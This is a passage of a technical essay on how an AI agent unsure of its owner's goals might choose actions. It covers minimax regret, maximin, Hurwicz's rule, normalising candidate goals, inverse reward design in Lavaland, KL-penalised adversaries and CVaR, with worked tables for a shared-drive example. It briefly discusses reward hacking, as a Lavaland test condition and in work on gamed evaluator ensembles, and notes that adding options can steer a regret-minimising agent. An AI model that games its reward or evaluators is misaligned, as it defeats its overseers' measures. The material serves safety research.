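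The drawback of full independence is that the choice depends on which other actions are available. Suppose the agent could also wipe the entire drive (action D), which would score 14 under G1 and −30 under G2.

| Action | Score under G1 | Score under G2 | Regret under G1 | Regret under G2 | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | −4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
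| C | 1 | 1 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| D | 14 | −30 | 0 | 31 | 31 |

None of the rules picks D. It has the lowest worst-case score and the highest maximum regret, and at p = 0.8 its expected value is 5.2, compared with 7.2 for A. But adding D raises the best achievable score under G1 from 10 to 14, which raises B's maximum regret from 4 to 8. A's maximum regret stays at 5 because it comes from G2. An agent that minimizes its maximum regret therefore switches from B to A, even though the scores of A and B and the probabilities of the goals are unchanged.

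Randomising reduces the effect but does not remove it. Before D was available, the mixture that minimises the largest expected regret gave A a probability of 3/8. With D available, it gives A 7/8 and B 1/8, and the expected regret is 4.5 under either goal. C already had a similar effect. If A and B are the only actions, each has a largest regret of 4 and the agent is indifferent between them. Adding C raises A's regret under G2 to 5, so the agent chooses B.

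Minimax regret satisfies a weaker condition, under which a new option can change the ranking of existing options only if it beats all of them in at least one state. Inventing mediocre plans therefore won't change how an agent ranks the plans it has already compared, but discovering one that is superb under one goal and terrible under another may. Anyone who can add options to the menu could use this to steer the agent from B to A.

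Menu dependence is easier to defend when somebody will judge the choice against its alternatives. *Games Against Nature*, a set of TU Delft lecture slides from 2010, recommends Savage's rule to elected officials, who may have to justify their decisions afterwards. An official who chose B would find that harder once the public knew that 14 points had been available. This defence doesn't apply to an agent working for someone who cares only about the result.

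Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, brings several versions of the axioms into one framework and treats menu dependence as the visible sign that an agent perceives ambiguity. It makes sense as a test because an agent with a single prior never shows it. For such an agent, expected regret is

$$\sum_g q(g) \max_{\pi'} U(\pi', g) - \sum_g q(g)\, U(\pi, g),$$

and the first term is the same for every policy. Minimising expected regret then amounts to maximising expected value, so options that the agent rejects can't matter. They start to matter when the agent takes the largest regret over several goals or priors.

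### No rule satisfies every axiom

The mathematician John Milnor compared the main rules in *Games Against Nature*, a 1951 RAND memorandum published in 1954. One rule is named after Pierre-Simon Laplace, who proposed giving every possibility the same probability when there is no evidence and then averaging. Another, from the economist Leonid Hurwicz, mixes an option's best and worst scores. The table shows the properties on which the four rules differ, restated for goals.

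| Property | Laplace | Maximin | Hurwicz | Minimax regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Listing the same goal twice changes nothing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adding a constant to every score under one goal changes nothing | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Adding an option never reorders the others | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

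Laplace's rule fails the test in the top row because its probabilities depend on how someone divides the possibilities. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, gives an example with two states, in which one option scores 8 and 2 and the other scores 1 and 7. With equal probabilities, the first option averages 5 and the second 4. Splitting the second state into two duplicates changes the averages to 4 and 5, which reverses the preference.

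Critics often treat this as a decisive objection to Laplace's rule. Gustafsson argues that the objection would count against every plausible rule, because none can ignore duplicate states. One example has three options across three states, the last two of which were made by splitting a single state.

| Option | State 1 | State 2a | State 2b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| o2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
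| o3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Before the split, o1 scored 2 and 1 while o2 scored 1 and 2, so someone with no idea which state is more likely should be indifferent between them. If duplicates don't matter, they are still equally good after the split. But o3 has the same scores as o2 in a different order, so o2 and o3 are equally good, and therefore so are o1 and o3. This contradicts the principle that a dominating option is strictly better, because o3 is better than o1 in state 2a and never worse. A rule therefore has to violate at least one of the assumptions. Maximin violates that principle. For example, it ties C with an action that scores 3 under G1 and 1 under G2, since both have a worst score of 1. Minimax regret violates the principle too, and it also lets added options change the order of the others.

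The lecturer at TU Delft prefers Laplace's rule because they consider it very important that new options don't reorder the old ones, and consider duplicates unimportant. Duplicates matter more for candidate goals. A learning algorithm may produce a thousand reward functions that fit its data, 900 of which lead to the same behaviour. Equal probabilities would give that behaviour 90% of the total probability, more because of how the algorithm works than because of what anyone wants. A designer who averages should therefore assign probabilities to distinct goals, rather than let the number of listed reward functions determine them.

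### Hurwicz's mixture

Hurwicz proposed his rule in 1951 for people whose evidence is too thin to support any probabilities. The agent chooses the option with the highest value of

$$\alpha \max_{g} U(\pi, g) + (1-\alpha) \min_{g} U(\pi, g),$$

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses optimism. At α = 0 this is maximin, and at α = 1 the agent looks only at the best case. In the file example A is worth 14α − 4, B is worth 6α and C is worth 1, so the agent moves from C to B at α = 1/6 and from B to A at α = 1/2.

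Those are the same thresholds as for the probability p, but only because no action in the example does better under G2 than under G1. Suppose another action scores −4 under G1 and 10 under G2. Hurwicz's rule ranks it equal to A for any α, because the two have the same best and worst scores. At p = 0.8, however, its expected value is −1.2, against 7.2 for A. Hurwicz's rule applies α to each action's best score, whichever goal produces it, so a designer can't estimate α from evidence about what the owner wants.

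Hurwicz was more interested in the whole family of rules that depend only on the best and worst cases. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a short proof that four mild axioms lead to this family. First, preferences are transitive. Second, an option that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall, and one that is better in every state is better overall. Third, it doesn't matter which states get which scores. Fourth, merging two states changes nothing if each option scores the same in both. The proof uses similar steps to Gustafsson's. Reordering and merging states shows that scores of 0, 0 and 9 are exactly as good as scores of 0, 9 and 9, so the middle score can't matter.

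Suppose there are 100 candidate goals. One policy scores 9 under 99 of them and 0 under the other, while a second scores 9 under one and 0 under the remaining 99. Every rule that satisfies the four axioms treats these policies as equally good, which is hard to accept. A reader of the post reasonably concluded that someone who refuses to assign probabilities has no principled way to weigh the cases between the best and the worst.

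In another paper from 1951, Hurwicz applied the same mixture to the highest and lowest expected scores over a set of priors, which avoids this trouble as long as the set is not too wide. With p between 0.3 and 0.9, A's expected score runs from 0.2 to 8.6 and B's from 1.8 to 5.4. A pessimist picks B, and anyone with α above 1/3 picks A. A designer who uses this rule must justify both a range of probabilities and a degree of optimism.

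### From uncertain facts to uncertain goals

These axioms all concern people who don't know the facts but do know what they want. Some of them easily extend to uncertainty about goals. If one policy is better than another under every candidate goal, an agent unsure which goal is right has as much reason to prefer it as the businessman had to buy the property.

Whether hedging makes sense depends more on whose goals they are. In 1951 Savage defended the minimax rule mainly for groups, as Giocoli explains. He thought that a single person always has some probabilities to use, whereas a group whose members disagree may have no reason to put one member's beliefs above another's. An agent that serves several people with conflicting wishes is in a similar position, and tossing a coin gives each of them a chance. But an agent with one forgetful owner has only one set of wishes to serve, which it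 can try to estimate. If it tosses a coin instead, the result either serves those wishes or doesn't.

The most serious difficulty is that the axioms rely on comparisons of value between states. In Ellsberg's bets, $100 is worth the same whether the ball is red or black, so a person's choices reveal how likely they think each colour is. When the goal itself is uncertain, the value of a result depends on which goal is right. For any positive numbers $k_g$,

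$$\sum_g q(g)\, U(\pi, g) = \sum_g \frac{q(g)}{k_g} \left[k_g\, U(\pi, g)\right],$$

so an agent can change its probabilities and rescale the goals to match without changing any of its choices. In the file example, giving G1 a probability of 0.8 leads to the same choices as doubling every score under G1 and giving it a probability of 2/3. Savage's method of reading probabilities off preferences therefore can't separate how likely a goal is from how much is at stake if it is right.

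The worst-case rules have the same weakness. Puppe and Schlag consider one option that scores 0 in a bad state and 20 in a good one, and another that scores 1 and 10. If the only possible scores are 0 and 1 in the bad state and 10, 20 and 25 in the good one, maximin looks only at the bad state and picks the second option. But a rule that looks only at the good state and picks the first option also satisfies all of Milnor's axioms for maximin. Only the symmetry axiom compares scores across states, and it rules nothing out when no score is possible in both. The axioms for minimax regret also fail to single out one rule, even though regret uses only differences within each state. Puppe and Schlag prove that each set of axioms does single out its rule when the ranges of scores overlap. With uncertain goals, whether they overlap depends on the zero and the scale that the designer gives each goal.

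## Put the candidate goals on a common zero and scale

Ellsberg's bets all paid out in dollars, but candidate goals have no common measure, and their scores alone don't show how a point under one goal compares with a point under another. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) explain why in *Moral Uncertainty*. If a ranking of options and gambles satisfies the usual axioms of expected utility, numbers can represent it, but multiplying them all by a positive constant or adding any constant to them all represents the same ranking. A candidate goal therefore has no zero or unit until someone chooses them. Until then, asking which goal gives the lower score is like comparing 15 with 50 to decide whether 15 degrees Celsius is colder than 50 degrees Fahrenheit.

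### Shifting and stretching one goal

Suppose someone adds 5 points to every G2 score in the shared-drive example. C is still best under G2, followed by B and then A, with the same gaps between them, but maximin now picks B. The table shows what each rule picks if the agent has to choose a single action.

| Change to the G2 scores | Maximin | Minimax regret | Expected value at p = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
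| None | C | B | A |
| Add 5 | B | B | A |
| Add 20 | A | B | A |
| Multiply by 10 | C | C | B |

With 5 points added to every G2 score, the worst scores are 1 for A, 5 for B and 1 for C. With 20 points added, they are 10, 6 and 1. In the original table no action scores higher under G2 than under G1, so maximin picks the best action under G2. After the 20-point shift every action scores lower under G1, so maximin picks the best action under G1. The seemingly cautious choice of C therefore depended on where someone had put G2's zero.

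The shift doesn't change the ranking by expected value because every action gains the same amount. It doesn't change regrets because the best achievable score under G2 rises by the same amount as each action's score. Both rules still need a common unit. Multiplying the G2 scores by 10 raises the largest regret to 50 for A and 10 for B but leaves C's at 9, so minimax regret picks C. The expected values become 0, 4.8 and 2.8, so B replaces A as the action with the highest expected value. Maximin picks C before and after this change, but it needs a common unit too. Adding 5 to the original G2 scores makes maximin pick B. Dividing the shifted scores by 10 then makes the worst scores 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, so maximin picks C again.

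Economists have the same difficulty when they compare different people's welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes comparing units (whether one person gains more than another loses) from comparing levels (whether one person is better off than another). Adding up welfare requires only common units, while maximin requires common levels. An agent's scores are expected sums of rewards, and two such scales agree on levels throughout only if both their zeros and their units match. Without either kind of comparison, a version of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem applies. If there are at least three options, any rule that meets a short list of mild conditions lets one person dictate the ranking. An agent using such a rule would follow one candidate goal and ignore the others.

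The missing zero also causes trouble in the reward models that developers use to train chatbots. A reward model scores responses, and developers often train it on pairs in which people have marked the better response. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that this training fixes only the differences between scores. A model that adds a constant to every score for a given prompt fits the data equally well. If several models have different constants, taking the lowest score for each response is meaningless. The researchers therefore added a small penalty,

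$$\eta\,\left[r(x,y^{+}) + r(x,y^{-})\right]^2,$$

where $y^{+}$ and $y^{-}$ are the better and worse responses to prompt x and η is a small positive number. The penalty pulls the midpoint of each pair towards zero. This makes the minimum meaningful, although a score of zero now means roughly average for that prompt, which may still be bad.

Watching an expert doesn't reliably supply a scale either. Multiplying a reward function by ten leaves its best policies unchanged, and *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) notes that none of three standard models of expert behaviour identifies a single reward function. Some methods minimise a weighted average of the policy's shortfall over all the reward functions that fit. They don't need a common zero, but multiplying one of the reward functions by ten gives it ten times the influence.

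### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a worst-case planner for robots that required choosing a zero for reward. The paper treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence about what she wants. In its running example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She has only grass and dirt in mind, but the robot then comes across lava, which her reward function doesn't cover.

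Their central assumption is that designers tend to write proxy rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. Each trajectory, or path through the environment, has a list of features φ, such as how many cells of dirt and grass it crosses. A reward function is a list of weights w on those features, and the trajectory's score is $w^{\top}\phi$. The robot first plans with Alice's proxy $\tilde w$ on the training map and records the average features $\tilde\phi$ of the result. It then updates its prior P(w) over the true weights:

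$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{\exp(\kappa\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\, P(w).$$

The number κ is large if Alice is good at writing reward functions. Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every proxy she could have written. Dividing by Z(w) ensures that w gains probability only if Alice's proxy did well under w compared with the alternatives, not just because w gives high scores to everything. Computing Z(w) exactly would mean solving a planning problem for every possible proxy. The researchers either sample some proxies or sum over trajectories instead, which is like pretending that Alice demonstrated the behaviour κ times.

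Shifting all the training features by a constant provably leaves the robot's beliefs about the reward weights unchanged, so the inference doesn't need a common zero. The inference also leaves the robot unsure about lava, as it should be. The training map has no lava, so every lava weight fits Alice's proxy equally well, and the robot's beliefs about lava don't change from its prior.

The robot then has to plan with these beliefs. If it maximises expected reward, only the mean of the weights matters, because

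$$E[w^{\top}\phi(\xi)] = E[w]^{\top}\phi(\xi)$$

for every trajectory ξ. A robot that thinks the lava weight is equally likely to be +10 or −10 plans exactly like one that is certain it is 0, and drives across if that is quicker. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the effect in a small grid with one tile of unknown reward. Based on the mean reward, cutting through the tile is worth 8.0 and going round it 5.2. Subtracting two standard deviations lowers the value of cutting through to 2.7, and the agent goes round.

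A Bayesian could blame the prior. Most unfamiliar surfaces are worse for a robot than dirt, and a prior that reflected this would make the mean lava weight negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample a set of weights from its posterior and choose the trajectory whose worst score over the sample is highest.

### What happened in Lavaland

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in Lavaland, a simulated grid with target, dirt, grass and lava cells. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. In two simple versions, the robot had features that identified the terrain. One tested for side effects by introducing lava after training. The other tested for reward hacking by giving the robot two sensors that agreed during training, but in the test maps one read lava as grass and the other read it as a target.

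In two harder versions, the robot had no indicator for lava. It received only 50 numbers per cell, and their distribution depended on the terrain. Alice's intended proxy gave +1 for a target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. She either fitted it to the raw numbers by linear regression, using 1,000 samples of the familiar terrain, or trained a classifier to label the cells and assigned rewards to the labels.

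The researchers measured the share of runs that touched lava. In the simple versions, their robot reliably avoided lava, unlike one that took the proxy literally. The results with raw numbers were similar. Every method did worse with the classifier, partly because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as a target. However, this measure is a lenient test of a cautious planner, since a robot that never moves gets a perfect score.

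### Choosing what counts as zero

The robot's caution depended on how the researchers shifted the features, which they explain in an appendix. If the shift makes one of two actions score zero under every sampled weight, the robot will choose that action unless the other scores above zero under every weight.

In the shared-drive example, no action beats another under both goals, so whichever action is set to zero under both has the highest worst-case score. With A at zero, the worst-case scores are 0 for A, −4 for B and −9 for C. With B at zero, they are −4 for A, 0 for B and −5 for C. With C at zero, they are −5 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C.

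Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points.

| Reference point | What scores zero | What the robot tends to do when very unsure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial state | The starting position | Stay where it is |
| Training behaviour | The average features from the training map | Behave as it would have in training |
| Other trajectories | A soft maximum over all available trajectories | Pick a trajectory that compares well with the others under every sampled weight |

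The soft maximum is

$$c(w) = \log \int \exp\left(w^{\top}\phi(\xi)\right) d\xi,$$

which is close to the best achievable score when one trajectory is far better than the rest. Subtracting it therefore gives something close to minimax regret. If we replace the integral with a sum over the three actions on the shared drive, the worst scores become −5.32 for A, −4.02 for B and −9.02 for C, so the agent picks B.

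The researchers also tried two ways of taking the minimum. The adversary can choose one reward function for the whole trajectory or, more pessimistically, a new one at each step. Suppose a path crosses one lava cell and one ice cell. One sampled reward function gives them +5 and −5, and another gives them −5 and +5. The path's worst score is 0 if the adversary must keep one function and −10 if it can switch.

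The researchers compared these variants on the two simple versions before running the main experiment. Taking the minimum at each step made the biggest difference and was much more robust than taking it over the whole trajectory. They suspect this was a side effect of using a small sample, because the whole-trajectory version needs a single sampled function that captures the worst case for every type of terrain, while the per-step version can use a different function for each. Training behaviour was the best reference point, probably because the test maps were similar enough to the training maps that the robot could usually find a familiar kind of route. The researchers expect the best reference point to depend on the situation, since a robot in a very different environment might have nothing familiar to return to.

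They also acknowledge that such a robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so it would keep away from an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it does from lava. They expect that it will need to ask the designer questions. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, calls this avoidance of good surprises "blindness to success". Liampas scored each cell of a 12-by-12 grid either by its lowest reward across 10 or 100 sampled reward functions, or by its average reward minus 1 or 100 times the variance. The average minus 1 times the variance worked best. The agent stayed close to its starting point in the trajectories plotted for the 100-sample minimum and the 100-times variance penalty.

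A penalty on variance doesn't remove the need for a common zero. In the shared-drive example with p = 0.8, an agent that subtracts the variance from the expected score picks C. If someone adds 5 to the G2 scores, it picks B, and if they add 20, it picks A, as with maximin.

### Comparing moral theories

The problem is hardest when someone is unsure which moral theory is right. Utilitarianism ranks outcomes by total wellbeing, while prioritarianism gives extra weight to gains for people who are worse off. *Moral Uncertainty* shows that we can't match their units by assuming that saving a second life is equally valuable under both, because the exchange rate would then depend on how long that person had already lived. Suppose each person saved gains nine years, and the prioritarian values a lifetime at the square root of its length. If the second person has lived 16 years, the gain is 9 for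 the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 for the prioritarian. If they have lived 64 years, the gains are 9 and about 0.54. One prioritarian unit is therefore worth 9 utilitarian units in the first case and about 17 in the second.

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best available option as equally good under every theory, and the worst as equally bad. In the shared drive example, A then scores 1 and 0, B scores 0.56 and 0.8, and C scores 0 and 1, so maximin picks B. With this scaling, maximin and minimax regret always pick the same option, because the best achievable score is 1 under every goal and regret is 1 minus the score.

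Andrew Sepielli objected that Lockhart's choice was arbitrary, and the economist Amartya Sen had earlier made the same objection to a similar rule for comparing different people's welfare. One could just as well equalise the distance from the average option to the best, or from the worst to the average. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, argue that a good method gives equally probable theories an "equal say", and that all three methods fail. Sophie, for example, might have 99% confidence in a utilitarian theory whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confidence in a theory on which every lie is absolutely wrong. If the two ranges are equal, a lie is as bad under one theory as ten billion lives of agony are under the other. Sophie would then have to tell a murderer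 the truth about where her family is, even if her confidence in the absolutist theory were only 0.000001%.

They prefer to equalise the variance of the scores by dividing each theory's scores by their standard deviation. In one argument for this, each theory is a point whose coordinates are its scores for each option. A theory that gives every option the same score has no influence on the choice, and the straight-line distance from the nearest such theory is proportional to the standard deviation. Other measures of distance lead to other methods, including Lockhart's. In a second argument, a theory's influence is how much a small increase in its probability improves the expected result by its own standards. Equalising this influence also leads to equal variances. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), which deals with filling in missing parts of images, applies a similar correction by removing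 differences in both scale and variance before combining reward models.

Variance normalisation sets each goal's unit but not its zero. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord can ignore the zero because they maximise expected value, but a designer who uses maximin has to choose one. In the shared-drive example, with equal variances, maximin picks B if each goal's zero is set at the average action's score, and C if it is set at C's score.

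Critics object to giving theories equal influence. They argue that a theory, unlike a person, cannot be treated unfairly, and that if little is at stake under one theory, equalising the variances hides that fact. For example, if an agent's owner has said that losing the files would be a disaster, equalising the variances discards useful evidence. The objection is weaker when there is no fact about how two theories compare, which is the case *Moral Uncertainty* addresses.

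Variance also depends on how the options are counted. In an example from the book, two theories each have a variance of 54 over four options. Counting one of those options as two equivalent options changes the variances to 59.2 and 66.2, so the theories no longer have equal influence. The book's solution is to give each option a size that is divided when the option is split, but someone still has to choose the sizes.

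It is also unclear which options the normalisation should cover. MacAskill and Ord co-wrote both the article and the book, but the two give different answers. The article recommends normalising over all the decisions a person might face, because normalising separately for each decision can produce cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A) and prevents some decisions from having higher stakes than others. The book tentatively recommends using only the options in the current decision, since nobody can survey all possible options. For an agent, the book's approach would make even maximin depend on which actions are available. If we add wiping the whole drive as an action and reapply Lockhart's scaling, the worst scores become 0.69 for A, 0.38 for B, and 0 for both C and the new action, so maximin switches from B to A.

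Armstrong worked on the problem with the article's three authors and was less satisfied with the outcome. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, he writes that "in a certain sense, this work failed" because no method was clearly the best.

### What to fix before taking a worst case

Before using an adversary, a designer has to name an outcome that is equally good under every candidate goal and find a way to put the goals in the same units. This is often possible when one person's wishes are in doubt, because that person also wants things whose value isn't in doubt. The owner of the shared drive values an hour of their own time whichever goal is right. Suppose a point is worth an hour of the owner's time and leaving the drive untouched scores zero under both goals. The original numbers are then comparable, and maximin picks C for a good reason, because C is the only one of the three actions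 that beats doing nothing under both goals.

The reference point should also be safe for the agent to fall back on, because the agent will do so whenever nothing else beats it under every goal. Staying put is a reasonable fallback for a robot on a lawn but a bad one for a car on a motorway. If trajectories differ in length, the designer should add any constant once, to the whole trajectory's score, since a point added at every step would reward the agent for taking longer.

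It is best to fix each goal's zero and scale before the agent starts searching for plans, so that the plans it finds can't change them. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) does this for AI judges that score responses. It subtracts an offset from each judge's scores and divides the result by a scale, both set using data kept apart from search, training and final evaluation. Converting scores to ranks does not by itself justify adding them across judges.

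The zero doesn't have to be exact. On the shared drive, maximin still picks C if someone lowers every G2 score by the same amount, or raises every G2 score by the same amount and that amount is less than 1 point. It picks B if the increase is between 1 and 10 points, and A if it is more than 10. A designer who can't tell which range contains the right zero has no grounds for following maximin's choice, and should use expected value or minimax regret, which need only a common unit.

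## Limit what the adversary may do

Once the candidate goals share a zero and a scale, the designer still has to decide how much power to give the adversary. On the shared drive, an adversary who could choose any probability of G1 from 0.3 to 0.9 led the agent to pick B, which neither expected value nor plain maximin picks. People who disagree about whether an agent should average or assume the worst are therefore mostly disagreeing about how far the adversary may move the agent's probabilities. (Not entirely, since Savage's axioms allow no movement at all, and minimax regret changes what the adversary is trying to achieve.)

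### A budget or a price

The usual measure of movement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If the agent's beliefs about the goals are P and the adversary replaces them with Q, it is

$$D(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_g Q(g) \log \frac{Q(g)}{P(g)}.$$

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero if Q and P are the same, and it grows as Q puts more weight on goals that are unlikely under P. It is infinite if Q gives any probability to a goal that has zero probability under P, so this adversary can't use a goal that the designer left out of P.

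A designer can give the adversary a fixed budget of nats. On the shared drive, lowering the probability of G1 from 0.8 to 1/2, where A and B tie, takes 0.22 nats. Lowering it to 1/6, where B and C tie, takes 0.93, and lowering it to zero takes 1.61. The agent picks A if the budget is below 0.22, B if it is between 0.22 and 0.93, and C if it is larger. A budget of 1.61 nats or more gives ordinary maximin.

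Alternatively, the adversary can choose any Q but has to pay a price of β per nat. The policy's score is then

$$\min_Q \left[\sum_g Q(g)\,U(\pi,g) + \beta\, D(Q \,\|\, P)\right].$$

Setting the derivative for each goal to zero, while keeping the total probability at 1, gives the adversary's best choice:

$$Q^*(g) = \frac{P(g)\,e^{-U(\pi,g)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_g P(g)\,e^{-U(\pi,g)/\beta}.$$

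The adversary shifts probability towards the goals under which the policy does badly. Since log(Q*/P) equals −U/β − log Z, the scores cancel when we substitute Q* into the first formula. What remains is the effective score

$$\tilde U(\pi) = -\beta \log E_P\left[e^{-U(\pi,g)/\beta}\right].$$

If the agent has to choose a single action on the shared drive, it makes these choices:

| β | A | B | C | Choice |
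| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 6.31 | 4.65 | 1.00 | A |
| 5 | 2.96 | 4.09 | 1.00 | B |
| 0.5 | −3.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 | C |

The agent chooses B for any β between 0.62 and 7.21, A above that range, and C below it. The range is wide, so the designer doesn't need a precise value of β.

A penalty also makes the adversary shift the probability most against the plans whose scores depend most on the goal. At β = 5, it lowers the probability of G1 to 0.20 against A but only to 0.55 against B. It leaves the probability at 0.8 against C, because C scores the same under both goals. An adversary with a fixed limit on the shift would move the probability equally far against A and B.

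### From the mean to the minimum

When β is large, expanding the exponential and the logarithm gives

$$\tilde U(\pi) \approx \text{mean} - \frac{\text{variance}}{2\beta},$$

which is exact if the policy's scores follow a normal distribution. As β grows, the second term vanishes and the agent maximises expected value. When β is small, the lowest score dominates the sum. If that score is m and its goal has probability p, the effective score is close to m + β log(1/p). For B at β = 0.5, this is 0 + 0.5 log 5, or 0.80. As β shrinks to zero, only the minimum is left.

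*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) connects, through this formula, three rules developers use to combine several reward models' scores for the same chatbot response. The formula approaches the average score as β becomes large and the lowest score as β becomes small. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals the average minus a multiple of the variance.

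The variance form is inaccurate when β is small and the scores aren't close to normally distributed. At β = 0.5 it gives B a score of 4.8 − 5.76 = −0.96, although B can't score less than 0. Hahami and colleagues find the same fault in an example with ten reward models, where eight rate a response highly and two flag it. They still recommend the variance form for small groups of models, because one unusually low score can dominate the exact formula. But with five models, the estimated variance has a relative error of about 71%.

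The coefficient β is in points per nat, so a designer who multiplies every score by ten must also multiply β by ten. The zero point of each goal's scores still matters, because adding 5 to every G2 score has the same effect on the agent's choice as multiplying G2's weight by $e^{-5/\beta}$. At β = 5, this switches the agent from B to A. As β grows, the factor approaches 1 and the agent approaches maximizing expected value, which doesn't need a common zero.

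A more serious weakness is that the effective score depends exponentially on the stakes. Suppose the designer adds a one-in-a-million goal under which C scores −100. At β = 20, C's effective score is still 0.997. At β = 5 it is about −31, because the adversary raises the goal's probability from one in a million to 99.8%. A designer who uses a KL price has to check the most extreme scores on the list carefully, even those of very unlikely goals.

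### Percentiles and the average of the worst cases

Percentile criteria limit pessimism by ignoring a policy's worst scores. The designer chooses a level τ and judges each policy by its τ-quantile, which is the smallest score x such that the policy scores x or less with probability at least τ. *Quantile Maximization* shows that the lowest quantile gives maximin and the highest gives a rule that depends only on the best case. Regan and Boutilier describe a percentile criterion that Delage and Mannor applied to uncertain rewards. They consider it somewhat less pessimistic than maximin, but point out that it is not fully Bayesian and does not bound performance.

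On the shared drive, when G1 has probability 0.8, the agent picks C if τ is at most 0.2 and A if τ is higher. It never picks B. At τ = 0.25, A's quantile is 10, and would still be 10 if A scored −4,000 under G2 instead of −4. But if the probability of G2 rises from 0.20 to 0.26, A's quantile drops from 10 to −4. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives* (2026) gives this sensitivity to small changes in the distribution as one reason quantiles are hard to optimise.

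Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, averages the scores over the worst fraction α of the probability instead of using a single score. With α = 0.3, the worst 30% of A's outcomes consists of a 20% chance of scoring −4 and a 10% chance of scoring 10, so A's CVaR is (0.2 × −4 + 0.1 × 10)/0.3, or 0.67. B's is 2 and C's is 1, so the agent picks B. It picks A if α is above 0.4 and C if α is below 0.24.

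CVaR also corresponds to a limited adversary, one that may multiply the probability of any goal by at most 1/α, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. At α = 0.3, the one-in-a-million goal can't rise above about one in 300,000, and it lowers C's score by less than a thousandth of a point. This is why Hahami and colleagues suggest quantile-based measures such as CVaR when extreme scores are common. But the cap relies on the original probabilities being roughly right. A rival who can bring about the bad case, as the forger on the shared drive can, may make it more likely than 1/α times the designer's estimate.

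### One choice or many

An agent that acts repeatedly also needs a rule about when the adversary chooses the reward. If the adversary can choose it separately at each step, a designer can solve the maximin problem one step at a time. Regan and Boutilier reject separate choices for minimax regret because they give the adversary too much power, and require the same reward function at every step.

On the two drives where the goals had opposite effects, choosing A both times earns 6 points under either goal. An adversary who can pick a different goal for each drive reduces this to −8. An owner whose wishes are fixed can't hold both goals, so the agent would be preparing for something impossible. Letting the adversary pick separately for each drive makes sense if the goal can change along the way, or if each step involves a different unknown.

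When a penalty limits the adversary instead of a fixed set, letting it choose once for all the drives can be more dangerous than letting it choose separately for each. Suppose there are four drives like the first, with the same goal for all of them and β = 20. If the adversary is penalized separately for each drive, the agent picks A every time. If it is penalized once for a change of belief that covers all four, the effective β for each drive is 5, and the agent picks B every time. When the penalty applies only once, lengthening the task without changing β therefore makes the agent more pessimistic.

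The adversary's timing also determines whether randomising helps. Hahami and colleagues apply their formula to each response separately, so their adversary can react to whichever response the chatbot draws. Unlike the agent in Grand-Clément's example, the chatbot can't protect itself by randomising.

### A penalty that hides an adversary

Developers often limit the agent instead of the adversary. They start from a reference policy π₀, such as a chatbot's behaviour before its final training, and charge the agent λ for each nat by which it departs from that policy:

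$$\max_\pi \sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a) - \lambda\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

This penalty is equivalent to a game against an adversary who alters the reward. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove a general version. For a wide class of penalties, the best policy under the penalty is also a best policy, with no penalty, for some worst-case reward function. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, work out exactly which rewards the adversary may choose. For a KL penalty, the adversary may subtract any amounts Δ(a) from the rewards that satisfy

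$$\sum_a \pi_0(a)\, e^{\Delta(a)/\lambda} \leq 1.$$

To see why, treat the terms of this sum as the probabilities of another policy, which add up to at most 1. The divergence of π from that policy can't be negative, and rearranging this fact gives

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,\Delta(a) \leq \lambda\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

Therefore, no permitted alteration can lower the agent's score by more than the penalty does. The alteration Δ(a) = λ log(π(a)/π₀(a)) lowers it by exactly that amount, so the penalised score equals the worst score over the set of permitted alterations.

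Suppose the reference policy on the shared drive is that of a careful assistant who picks A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The rewards are the expected scores at p = 0.8, and λ is 2. The best policy gives each action a probability proportional to $\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\lambda}$.

| Action | Reference probability | Reward | New probability | Adversary's change | Altered reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
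| A | 0.1 | 7.2 | 0.46 | −3.05 | 4.15 |
| B | 0.3 | 4.8 | 0.42 | −0.65 | 4.15 |
| C | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.12 | +3.15 | 4.15 |

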